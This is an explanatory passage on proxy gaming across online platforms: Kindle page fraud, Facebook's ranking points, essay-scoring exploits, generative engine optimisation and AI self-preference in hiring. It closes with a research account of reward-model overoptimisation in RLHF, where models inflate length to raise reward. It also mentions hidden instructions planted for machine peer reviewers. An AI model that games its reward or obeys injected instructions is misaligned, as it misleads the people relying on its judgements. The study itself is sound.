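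| Book and reader | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30-page booklet, finished | $1.30 | $0.18 |
| 300-page novel, finished | $1.30 | $1.80 |
| 300-page novel, abandoned at page 50 | $1.30 | $0.30 |
| 3,000-page file, reader jumps to the end | $1.30 | $18.00 |

The practice in the last row was possible because a Kindle registers which page a reader is on but not whether she has read it, as Schneier explains in *Amazon Unlimited Fraud*. *Scammers Exploiting Kindle Unlimited To Fake Book Reads For Quick Profits* quotes the author Ann Christy describing a link on page 1 that offered the chance to win a tablet and a gift card. The link took the reader to the back of a 3,000-page book, and Amazon paid for all the pages in between. The same weakness meant that an honest author got nothing if a reader finished a novel and flipped back to the front before her device reported to Amazon.

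Other publishers padded their files with extra material, such as novels they had already sold, which authors call book stuffing. This is not always clearly wrong, since a subscriber may want a second novel. But authors were paid from a fixed pool, so padding took money from other authors. Suppose the pool is $6,000 for a million pages, or 0.6 cents a page. If stuffed books add 250,000 unread pages to the count, the rate falls to 0.48 cents and every honest author loses a fifth of her income from the pool.

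In 2016 Amazon blamed "a small minority of publishers" and began to remove books, according to Techdirt. It objected to confusing links and misplaced tables of contents, because a table of contents at the back gives readers a reason to jump there. Amazon was treating the position of the table of contents as a proxy for dishonesty, and it also blocked a book by the novelist Walter Jon Williams, who had put his at the back without trying to make readers skip ahead.

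In *Kindle Unlimited*, Gaughran accuses Amazon of a "catch-and-release" approach that let the worst offenders return. Under the rules in Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+*, authors now earn money only the first time a subscriber reads each page, and Amazon counts in standardised pages. Authors therefore can't earn more from larger type or repeated visits, though they can still earn more by adding text.

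### Thirty points for a comment

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's feed would favour interaction between friends and family. He cited research that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being. He also said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, use internal documents to describe Facebook's new proxy, a points system for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). A like earned one point. A reaction such as the angry face, or a reshare without added text, earned five. A significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points based on how closely the people knew each other.

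According to the documents, the company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave the site. The change worked by the company's measures. People spent less time there, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

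But people also comment to insult or argue. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook about one of its posts, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. If Facebook classed all the comments as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes. Peretti said that BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

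Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new ranking. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

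All these sources had something to gain. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs nasty posts has a motive to blame an algorithm instead of itself. The 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own work. But the parties admitted to conduct they thought was bad, and similar complaints came from Taiwan and India. These accounts are some of the most direct evidence available that a ranking changed what people wrote.

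The broader figures are weaker evidence of the ranking's effect. Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. That period began before the ranking changed, and the clashes would have made people angrier anyway. In 2019 the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles about abortion, religion and guns had risen on Facebook and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. Nieman Lab cautioned that such posts might have risen regardless of the ranking.

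#### What Facebook's researchers found

When Facebook surveyed its users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down. Its data scientists traced much of the problem to reshares, which contained far too much misinformation and violent content. The ranking gave extra credit to posts likely to draw comments and shares further down a chain of reshares, from people with no connection to the original writer. Tests showed that reducing this credit for political and health information reduced the spread of false posts, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

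The researchers wanted to extend the change to other subjects. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the proxy metric that the change was meant to repair.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that partisan divisions had grown for decades before the platform existed, and that a ranking change had not caused them. This is fair, but the researchers' complaint was that the ranking made the divisions worse. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) reports a more interesting objection from Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, who had argued that trying to make conversations more civil was "paternalistic".

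In August 2021 Facebook said it was gradually giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would again treat political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts, using signals such as likes and views.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Kaplan's objection is strong if people want the angry posts. Clicks and comments can't show whether they do, because those are the measures in dispute. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people directly in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

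In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and hid them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant rated both sets, mixed in random order, without knowing which feed each tweet came from. The chronological feed served as a baseline because it reflects the user's deliberate choice of whom to follow.

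The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings usually vary. Participants answered the questions about political sides only for tweets they had marked as political.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | | +0.24 |
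| Reader's opinion of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | | +0.08 |
| Wish to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. Authors in the ranked feed also expressed more sadness and anxiety. Readers reported feeling happier with the ranked feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted an increase in happiness and a decrease in the other three emotions, since a platform wants people to come back.

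The last row is the most relevant to Kaplan's argument. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet they liked its tweets only slightly more overall than those in a chronological feed, and they liked its political tweets less. Since the overall difference was positive, the ranking must have done better on other subjects. Abolishing it would remove that benefit too.

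#### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, −1 if she did not, and 0 if she was indifferent. They kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets and broke ties at random. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the one ranked by Twitter.

But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. When asked what they want, people apparently choose less abuse of themselves and less disagreement, which isn't the same as civil debate. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell a good deal and readers didn't see more of their own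 side.

There were only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so few may have come from polite opponents. A platform could draw on many more. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and they gave their opinions right after reading each tweet. Their feelings may not have lasted. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking on political hostility over up to three months.

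The audit may also understate the ranking's total effect, because it measures only what the ranking selects from existing tweets. The people who wrote the tweets in the chronological feed had learned what Twitter rewarded too. If they had become angrier over the years, both feeds would contain the change and the comparison would not show it.

#### Replies on X

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X (called Twitter until 2023) in the autumn of 2024. The researchers asked users about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking promoted from among those posts correlated slightly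 negatively with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Replies may be the cause. The posts people favourited or reposted generally matched their values, but those they replied to matched much less, and the ones Democrats replied to slightly conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded interactions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favourite. Facebook's ratio was similar, with 30 points for a comment and one for a like. Someone who replies to a post to say it is wrong may therefore see more posts like it.

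Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test. Their records of individual behaviour cover only 961 interactions by 149 people on one day. The partisan difference may also be specific to X. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (2025) compared posts by the same users on seven platforms and found no significant overall link between a news source's political leaning and the engagement it received.

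## How do people write when software grades, screens or cites their text?

Links, clicks and viewing time come from other people, but a program that grades essays measures only the essay, and the student controls every word of it. Web writers had similar control when search engines ranked pages mostly by their words.

Ellis Batten Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, accepted that a computer couldn't tell whether a student had chosen her words well. But it could count how many of the words were missing from a list of common ones, and students with good diction probably use more uncommon words. Page called the quality he cared about a "trin" and its countable substitute a "prox", which correspond to target and proxy. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) quotes his definitions and argues that automated scoring hasn't really progressed beyond them.

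### How a program grades an essay

Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE exam for graduate-school applicants and the TOEFL English test, scores essays with a program called e-rater. The program computes about ten numbers for each essay. Two measure vocabulary by how rare the words are and how many letters they have on average. Two measure structure by how many paragraphs or similar units the essay has and how long they are. Others count errors or measure the variety of sentences. E-rater multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict a grade from 1 to 6.

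Developers choose the weights that bring the totals as close as possible to the grades people have already given a set of essays. Longer words can therefore raise an essay's score just because students who used them also tended to get better grades, even if nobody believes that long words make an essay good.

Length has some value as a proxy for writing skill, because people who write easily produce more in a 30-minute exam. But it can badly underrate good short texts. Mark Shermis, a supporter of automated scoring, ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early programs, and they gave it only 2s and 3s.

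### Nonsense with top marks

In 2014 Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at MIT, and three undergraduates built BABEL, a program that generates a gibberish essay from up to three keywords. They met once a week for four weeks to build it. One of its essays contains the words "student is both inquisitive and tranquil". BABEL's essays got high scores from all four scoring programs the group could try.

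Perelman then paid to use ETS's online practice test for the GRE and submitted 19 pairs of BABEL essays. All 38 essays scored between 4 and 6, and 16 got a 6. BABEL generated about 500 words at a time, so he made longer essays by mixing paragraphs from two essays with the same keywords. Of the 16 essays that got a 6, 14 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the 1,000-word limit.

ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated over 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five exam tasks. E-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none as suspicious. A newer version scored the essays somewhat lower on most of the tasks, but still much higher than they deserved.

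Cahill and colleagues suggest that this happens because e-rater uses the value of each measurement without checking whether a student would ever produce it. The words in BABEL essays were so rare that their vocabulary measurements hardly overlapped with those of real essays with similar scores. A formula that adds points for rarer words keeps adding them far outside the range that human graders had seen, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

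They then trained a second program to recognise BABEL essays from the same measurements. It correctly sorted all of the roughly 41,000 test essays, which were not used in training. It flagged fewer than 100 of roughly 435,000 essays from real exams, and human graders had given nearly all of those a 1 or marked them as impossible to score. ETS received a patent of the same title (2023) for the method.

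Perelman calls this a solution in search of a problem, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. But students can memorise some rare words and write more than they need to. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to produce anything like a BABEL essay, and they concede that an essay containing only some nonsense would be harder to catch.

### What agreement with human graders proves

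Defenders of automated scoring usually argue that its scores agree with those of human graders. For the GRE, ETS also had a safeguard, which Perelman quotes from its website. At least one trained person graded every essay. The human score and e-rater's had to "closely agree" for ETS to average them. Otherwise, a second person graded the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores.

Checking e-rater's score against a human grader's works well against the nonsense essays that BABEL generates. The human would give such an essay a very low score, the two scores would differ widely, and ETS would discard e-rater's.

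Checking e-rater's score against a human grader's works less well against padding. Suppose a one-point difference counts as close agreement, and a student whose essay deserves a 3 adds some rare words and two unnecessary paragraphs. The human grader still gives it a 3, but e-rater gives it a 4, so the student gets 3.5. Averaging limits her gain to half a point, but nobody reviews the essay again because the two scores count as agreeing.

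A program can agree with human graders on most essays and still be easy to fool. Suppose e-rater comes within one point of the human score on 95% of honest essays. Then two students in every 100 learn to game it so well that it always scores them two points too high. Overall agreement falls only to about 93%, even though e-rater is wrong about every student who games it. If ETS measured agreement before anybody knew the formula, the figure would still be 95%, as in the recipe example before anybody started padding.

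On one GRE essay, e-rater scored test-takers from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human graders did. ETS researchers offered coaching schools as a possible explanation, because these schools have students memorise long passages that are grammatical but slightly off topic. Perelman thinks the gap may also arise partly because e-rater is poor at detecting misused articles, such as "a" and "the". E-rater also scored African American test-takers lower than human graders did, which gaming can't explain.

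Another ETS study found that gaming the software with vocabulary may not raise scores much. Researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that this changes only ten words in a 200-word essay. Students who wanted a higher score could change many more, or write a longer essay.

Students also write for human graders. An article from the early 1980s described graders at Brooklyn College finding a batch of papers that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph by paragraph. The graders recognised the coaching at once, but Perelman argues that a grading program would have rewarded it.

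Padding and needlessly long words are bad style, but nobody reads an exam essay for its information, so they mostly harm the students, who spend their practice time learning to write badly. Based on research into other kinds of test preparation, Perelman predicts that teachers will drill word lists if machines grade important exams. He doesn't measure how much students' writing has changed.

Australia planned to have software score the writing in its national school tests by 2020, but postponed the plan indefinitely after criticism from Perelman and others.

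*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) lists education among the fields where language models now help with both writing and assessment. A language model isn't restricted to ten measurements, so BABEL's nonsense would probably get high scores from one less often. But a student with access to the same model can ask it to grade her draft, change a paragraph and ask again. Students who wrote for e-rater rarely had such quick feedback, which could teach her the grader's quirks as well as the faults in her essay.

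### How an AI answer engine chooses its sources

A cook who wants to know why her pancakes are flat can now ask an AI answer engine instead of opening ten recipe pages. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, describe what typically happens next:

1. A language model turns her question into several simpler searches, perhaps one about flat pancakes and one about old baking powder.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages for these searches.
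3. In some systems, a language model summarises each page.
4. A language model writes the answer and attaches citations to its sentences.

The writer of a pancake page therefore has to get past two gatekeepers. The search engine must retrieve her page, which depends on the signals search engines have long used, and then the language model must use it in the answer. Even if both happen, she may not get a visitor, because the cook already has the answer.

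Aggarwal and colleagues called attempts to influence this process generative engine optimisation, or GEO. They measured a page's visibility by the share of the answer's words in sentences that cite it, giving more weight to sentences near the top. The cited pages' shares add up to 100%, so one page can gain share only if others lose it. They also had the language model GPT-3.5 judge each citation on seven points, such as its influence on the answer and how likely a reader would be to click on it.

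To test ways of rewriting a page, the researchers collected 10,000 questions and kept 1,000 for the final comparison. For each question, they took the top five Google results, chose one at random and had a language model rewrite it. GPT-3.5 then answered the question from the five pages. The table gives the rewritten page's average visibility, with the second measure rescaled to match the first.

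| Change to the page | Share of the answer | GPT-3.5's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | 24.7 |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| Make the prose more fluent | 24.7 | 21.9 |
| Cite sources | 24.6 | 21.9 |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 | 21.4 |
| Use simpler language | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Sound more authoritative | 21.3 | 22.9 |
| Add unusual words | 20.5 | 20.4 |
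| Repeat words from the question | 17.7 | 20.2 |

Adding quotations raised a page's share by 41%, while repeating keywords, an old SEO trick, lowered it. On the commercial engine Perplexity, quotations raised the share from 24.1 to 29.1, and repeating keywords lowered it to 21.9. But GPT-3.5's rating of the pages with repeated keywords on Perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.1, so the finding that repeating keywords no longer works depends on the measure.

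The results may not be good news for readers, even though careful writers do quote people, give figures and name their sources. Neither measure of visibility distinguishes true statistics from made-up ones, which take much less time to produce. In one of the paper's examples, an article about robots and jobs gained "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" and became 65.5% more visible. Aggarwal and colleagues present this as an improvement that adds no substantial new information, but a reader would probably take the 70% for new information and want to know where it came from.

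#### When every page does it

Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. When every page added citations, the page that Google had ranked first lost 30.3% of its visibility on average, and the fifth-ranked page gained 115.1%. The researchers think GEO could therefore help small publishers compete with large ones.

The fifth result on Google is already very successful, though, and most small sites would never reach the five pages that the model reads. A large percentage increase can also come from a small starting share. If the first page had 30% of the answer and the fifth had 8%, these changes would move about nine percentage points from the first to the fifth. Since the shares still add up to 100%, the five publishers together gain nothing from their work.

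The cook might still gain if the rewriting made her answer more useful, but the study measured only visibility. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) also measures how useful the answers are, so a method can't succeed just by getting a page cited in a worse answer.

### Tests with live pages

Most research on GEO gives the model a fixed set of pages, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out. This isolates the effect of rewriting a page but leaves out the search that selects pages for the model. Rewriting may make a page more likely to be cited once the model has it, but less likely to be found by the search. In SAGEO Arena, a simulation that included both stages, gains at the answer stage could disappear for this reason.

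For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published real web pages for 80 invented brands. Each brand had six versions of one product, with identical specifications and prices within 0.2% of a base price. One version kept its original text, and the other five were rewritten with different GEO methods. The researchers then gave the links to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and asked for a ranking.

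A method called CORE did best. Its version came first for 66% to 76% of the brands, depending on the engine, compared with about 17% expected by chance and no more than about 20% for any other version. But CORE had an advantage, because it repeatedly revises its text based on how a model ranks it, and in the last rounds it used rankings from ChatGPT itself. The other four methods had no feedback from the live engines.

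The test also made gaming easier than it would be for an honest shop, because the methods rewrote seven customer reviews along with each product description. A real seller couldn't do that without faking the reviews. The engines also received the links directly, so even this test on the live web provides little evidence about whether they would have found the pages.

Any two of the three engines agreed on the best version for only about half to two thirds of the brands. When the researchers listed the links in one fixed order, ChatGPT put CORE's version first for 73.8% of the brands. When they reversed the order, it did so for 93.8%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same descriptions and reviews in plain text, ranked CORE's version last on average and most often put the original first.

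Kong and colleagues also ran a program that checked the numbers in each description against the product's specifications. It flagged all 80 descriptions written by the "add statistics" method and only six of the 320 written by the other four methods. People who checked a sample of 50 descriptions agreed with the program every time. The descriptions with added statistics were plainly worse for shoppers because they contained numbers that the specifications contradicted or didn't support.

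### Lists that put their publisher first

An easier way to influence an answer engine's response is to publish a page that already contains the desired answer. A company that sells frying pans can write an article on the ten best frying pans and rank its own first. The article can help the company even if no person opens it, as long as an answer engine retrieves it.

In *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, a study for the SEO company Ahrefs, Allsopp (2025) examined 26,283 source URLs. Recently updated "best" lists, including some in which a brand ranked itself first, were the most prominent type of page among ChatGPT's sources. This may be partly because the questions put to ChatGPT asked for recommendations.

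*Self-promotional listicles analysis* (Wells, 2026) tracked 232,000 citations of 13,000 lists about software over 12 weeks. About 11% of the citations went to lists whose publisher had ranked its own product first. Peec AI, which ran the study, reports a figure of 3.6% for ChatGPT but more than 10% for Perplexity and Google's AI Mode. The rates stayed steady from December 2025 to February 2026, so the engines don't seem to have made a general correction in that time. The study covers only software, and Peec AI sells this kind of data.

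Being cited by AI search may not help a company that publishes a list ranking itself first. The SEO consultant Lily Ray examined such lists from companies that sell to other businesses in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*. When Google's AI features cited one of these lists, they left its publisher out of the recommendation 69% of the time and named established leaders instead. A company that pursues citations as a proxy for customers may therefore help its competitors, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

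These lists are worse for human readers than independent reviews because the writer chose the winner in advance. Readers who open the page can often see who published it and discount the ranking, but those who get the recommendation from an answer engine may not look at the source.

### Is GEO new, and can anybody measure it?

Many SEO practitioners doubt that GEO is a separate skill. Seer Interactive's *What It Takes To Rank In Google's AI Overviews in 2026* says that SEO methods are largely unchanged, and that Google confirmed this in its guide to optimising for its generative AI features. This is plausible for retrieval, since a page that search can't find can't be cited. It is less clear for the step where a language model chooses between pages, because Aggarwal and colleagues found that keywords could backfire there.

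Google has accordingly kept giving publishers much the same public advice, to write for people and not for its systems. But companies also change what their engines reward without announcing it. Seer Interactive's *The Proof* says ChatGPT used to combine several "top agency" lists and recommend companies its writer had never heard of. It says ChatGPT 5.5 runs additional searches before it answers, apparently to keep poor results out. Seer isn't a neutral source, because it is an agency whose clients had grown frustrated with such lists, but the change it describes would make a single self-promoting list less valuable.

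Measurement is also difficult because the same question can produce different answers. Suppose an engine names a cook's blog in 30% of its answers, whatever she writes. She asks it ten times, rewrites her page and asks ten more times. The number of mentions will rise by three or more about one time in nine by chance alone. She could easily conclude that the rewriting worked, and a consultant with fifty such clients would see several of these apparent successes.

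Kong and colleagues got similar rankings when they repeated a test with the same presentation. But publishers can't hold the rest of the web constant while they edit a page, and they usually depend on figures from companies that sell GEO tools.

### CVs written by the model that reads them

Employers use language models to sort CVs, and applicants use them to write CVs. Xu and colleagues tested whether a model favours CVs it wrote. They took 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models were common, removed the short summary at the top of each and had models write new ones from the rest of the CV. A model then saw two summaries of the same person and chose the one it judged stronger. Because language models acting as judges may favour longer text, the researchers kept the new summaries within a set range of lengths.

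Eight of the nine models chose their own summaries more often than the human ones. After the researchers adjusted for differences in quality, the larger models favored their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap was 82 points, which means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

The adjustment for quality is open to doubt because it relied on proxies much like e-rater's, such as word count, long words and the balance of verbs and adjectives. If the models' summaries were better in ways these features miss, some of the remaining gap would be justified. The researchers therefore also asked 18 people to compare summaries. All three models they tested this way tended to choose their own summary even when people preferred the human one. This is more convincing evidence of a bias, although each person judged only 30 pairs.

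The tendency persisted, though it was generally weaker, when models only polished the human summaries instead of writing new ones. When the researchers told the models not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the text, the gap fell from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3. Adding the votes of two small models reduced it further, to 30 and 23. But small models that show little preference may be worse at telling the summaries apart, in which case their votes would dilute good judgements as well as bad ones.

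#### What it could do to applicants

Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each round, a model shortlisted four of ten CVs. These were two versions of five people's CVs, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the model. Applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

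These figures come from a simulation in which half of the CVs used the right model. If every applicant used it, the advantage would disappear, because the employer would still have only four places. Applicants would then have to use the model just to keep up, as the recipe writers had to keep padding.

CVs might not become worse. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles and others in which help from an algorithm improved applicants' writing and increased hiring. Employers may well prefer clear summaries. But when all the summaries are equally polished, employers learn less from them about who can write, as with the upper second-class degree in Strathern's example.

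### A shared taste for machine-written text

The CV study's comparison with human-written summaries can't show whether a model favours its own writing or machine writing in general, because the only machine-written summaries in each model's comparison were its own. Results were mixed when models compared their own summaries with other models' summaries. DeepSeek-V3 tended to choose its own, but GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's over its own. No model showed a statistically significant bias towards itself when human judgements were the standard.

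For *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues collected descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 research papers and summaries of 250 films, all written by people, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then chose between the human text and a model's text in each pair.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed nearly 22,000 of these choices. On average, the models chose the machine-written text about 78% of the time for products, 63% for films and 61% for papers. But a model chose its own text only about two percentage points more often than its general taste and the text's general appeal would predict. That difference could be due to chance, and the data make a true difference much above four points unlikely. Żatuchin says readers should bear in mind that he runs a company that measures how AI engines describe brands, but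 he used public data that others can check.

In the runs that recorded the order of the texts, the typical model's choice depended on that order in about 40% of pairs. One model nearly always chose the first text, and another usually chose the second. Since every pair appeared in both orders, choosing by position pulls the results towards 50% and can't by itself create a preference for machine writing.

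If models mostly like the same things, rather than each favouring its own prose, one text can appeal to all of them. A seller then doesn't need to know which model a shopper uses, and writers have more reason to adopt the same style. Żatuchin reports that *What Generative Search Engines Like* found that 79% to 84% of the rules describing what an engine favours were common to Gemini, GPT and Claude. A text tuned closely to one system can still lose its advantage on others, which may be why Claude ranked the CORE pages last.

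All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, but human judges chose them 36% of the time. A seller who rewrote a description to suit these models would have made it less appealing to most shoppers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may choose differently.

For research papers, the average preference for machine-written abstracts was weaker, and an abstract is only a small part of what a reviewer should judge. But Xu and colleagues note that conferences and journals have begun to experiment with language models in peer review, and a small advantage could matter for borderline papers. Some researchers have gone further and put instructions to machine reviewers in their papers. A researcher who only lets a model polish her abstract, even if she does it to get a better rating from a machine, may also make it easier for people to read, particularly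 if English is not her first language.

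## What does online publishing teach about training AI on a proxy?

A researcher who wants a better rating from a machine reviewer can revise her abstract, check the score and repeat. Companies that train language models automate this loop and run it an enormous number of times. The scoring program is the gatekeeper, the model is the writer, and the training algorithm supplies the optimisation pressure. The target is an answer that is correct and useful to the person who asked.

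For open-ended questions, companies often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. Developers fit the scores so that an answer one point ahead of another should win about 73% of comparisons, and an answer two points ahead about 88%. The model being trained then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm usually also subtracts a penalty from the score if the model becomes too different from its original version. Nobody has to read the new answers, so training reinforces the reward model's mistakes along with its good judgements.

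### The point where more optimisation does harm

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need scores for both the target and the proxy, but paying people to judge every answer would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced human judges with a large reward model, whose scores they called "gold" and treated as the truth. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They could then optimise answers for a proxy and check the gold scores.

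They optimised for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A publisher who tries forty versions of a page and keeps whichever ranks best does this by hand. Reinforcement learning instead gradually changes the model itself.

The researchers used KL divergence to measure how far each method had moved the model from its starting point. KL divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the optimised model's answers. For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The curves use d, the square root of the divergence. With forty versions (n = 40), the divergence is about 2.7 and d is about 1.65.

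The average gold score R, counted from the starting model's average, followed these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is how fast optimisation improves the answers at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's errors lower the gold score later. Both are positive numbers that the researchers fitted to the data, and their values depend on the reward model.

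The best-of-n curve is αd − βd², so its slope is α − 2βd. The slope reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the gold score peaks at α²/4β. At twice that distance, the gold score is back where it started, and beyond that the answers are worse than if nobody had optimised them. (For reinforcement learning, the same steps put the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).)

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. These values are invented, but they show the shape:

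| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 1.65 | 0.97 |
| 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Forty answers already give 97% of the possible gain. Someone watching only the proxy score would see it rise all the way down the table and have no reason to stop at 147 answers.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and the curve also correctly predicted the results with 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

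Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more optimisation was possible before the gold score fell. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than chance. A larger writing model gave better answers to begin with and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller model's.

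Gao and his co-authors attribute most of the fall to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Independent bell-curve noise can make a proxy overstate an improvement, as with the top-ranked recipe pages, but it can't make the best-scoring answers get worse. They probably get worse only when optimisation reaches answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

#### What the curves leave out

The gold model is itself a proxy for people. If human judges like flattery and the gold model has learned this from them, flattering answers will get higher gold scores and count as an improvement. Gao and colleagues call this gap between labels and what people want the main limitation of their work. They also used only one family of models and one set of tasks. And d is unsuitable for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger d than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect.

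Gao's team found no simple formula for the effect of more human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one using a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were proportional to that square root, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase the gain by only 41%.

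For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (explaining 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%), so the exact formula is uncertain. But a straight line explained only 57%, so the diminishing returns are clear. Aouad and colleagues also show mathematically that the divergence designers allow should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Like Gao's team, they used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training the model that wrote them.

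Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores. A proxy can therefore fail in this way even when it isn't an explicit score.

### Longer answers and bold type

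By 2023, several research groups had noticed that RLHF made answers longer, but most had dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect on three sets of preferences. On one set, which covered general questions answered with the help of web pages, RLHF lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

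The researchers measured how much of the rise in reward came from length alone. They grouped answers by length, in bands 20 tokens wide, and compared scores before and after training within each band. Better content would raise scores within the bands. Such increases made up only 2% of the total gain on web questions, 27% on general conversation and 53% on technical questions. The rest came from longer answers.

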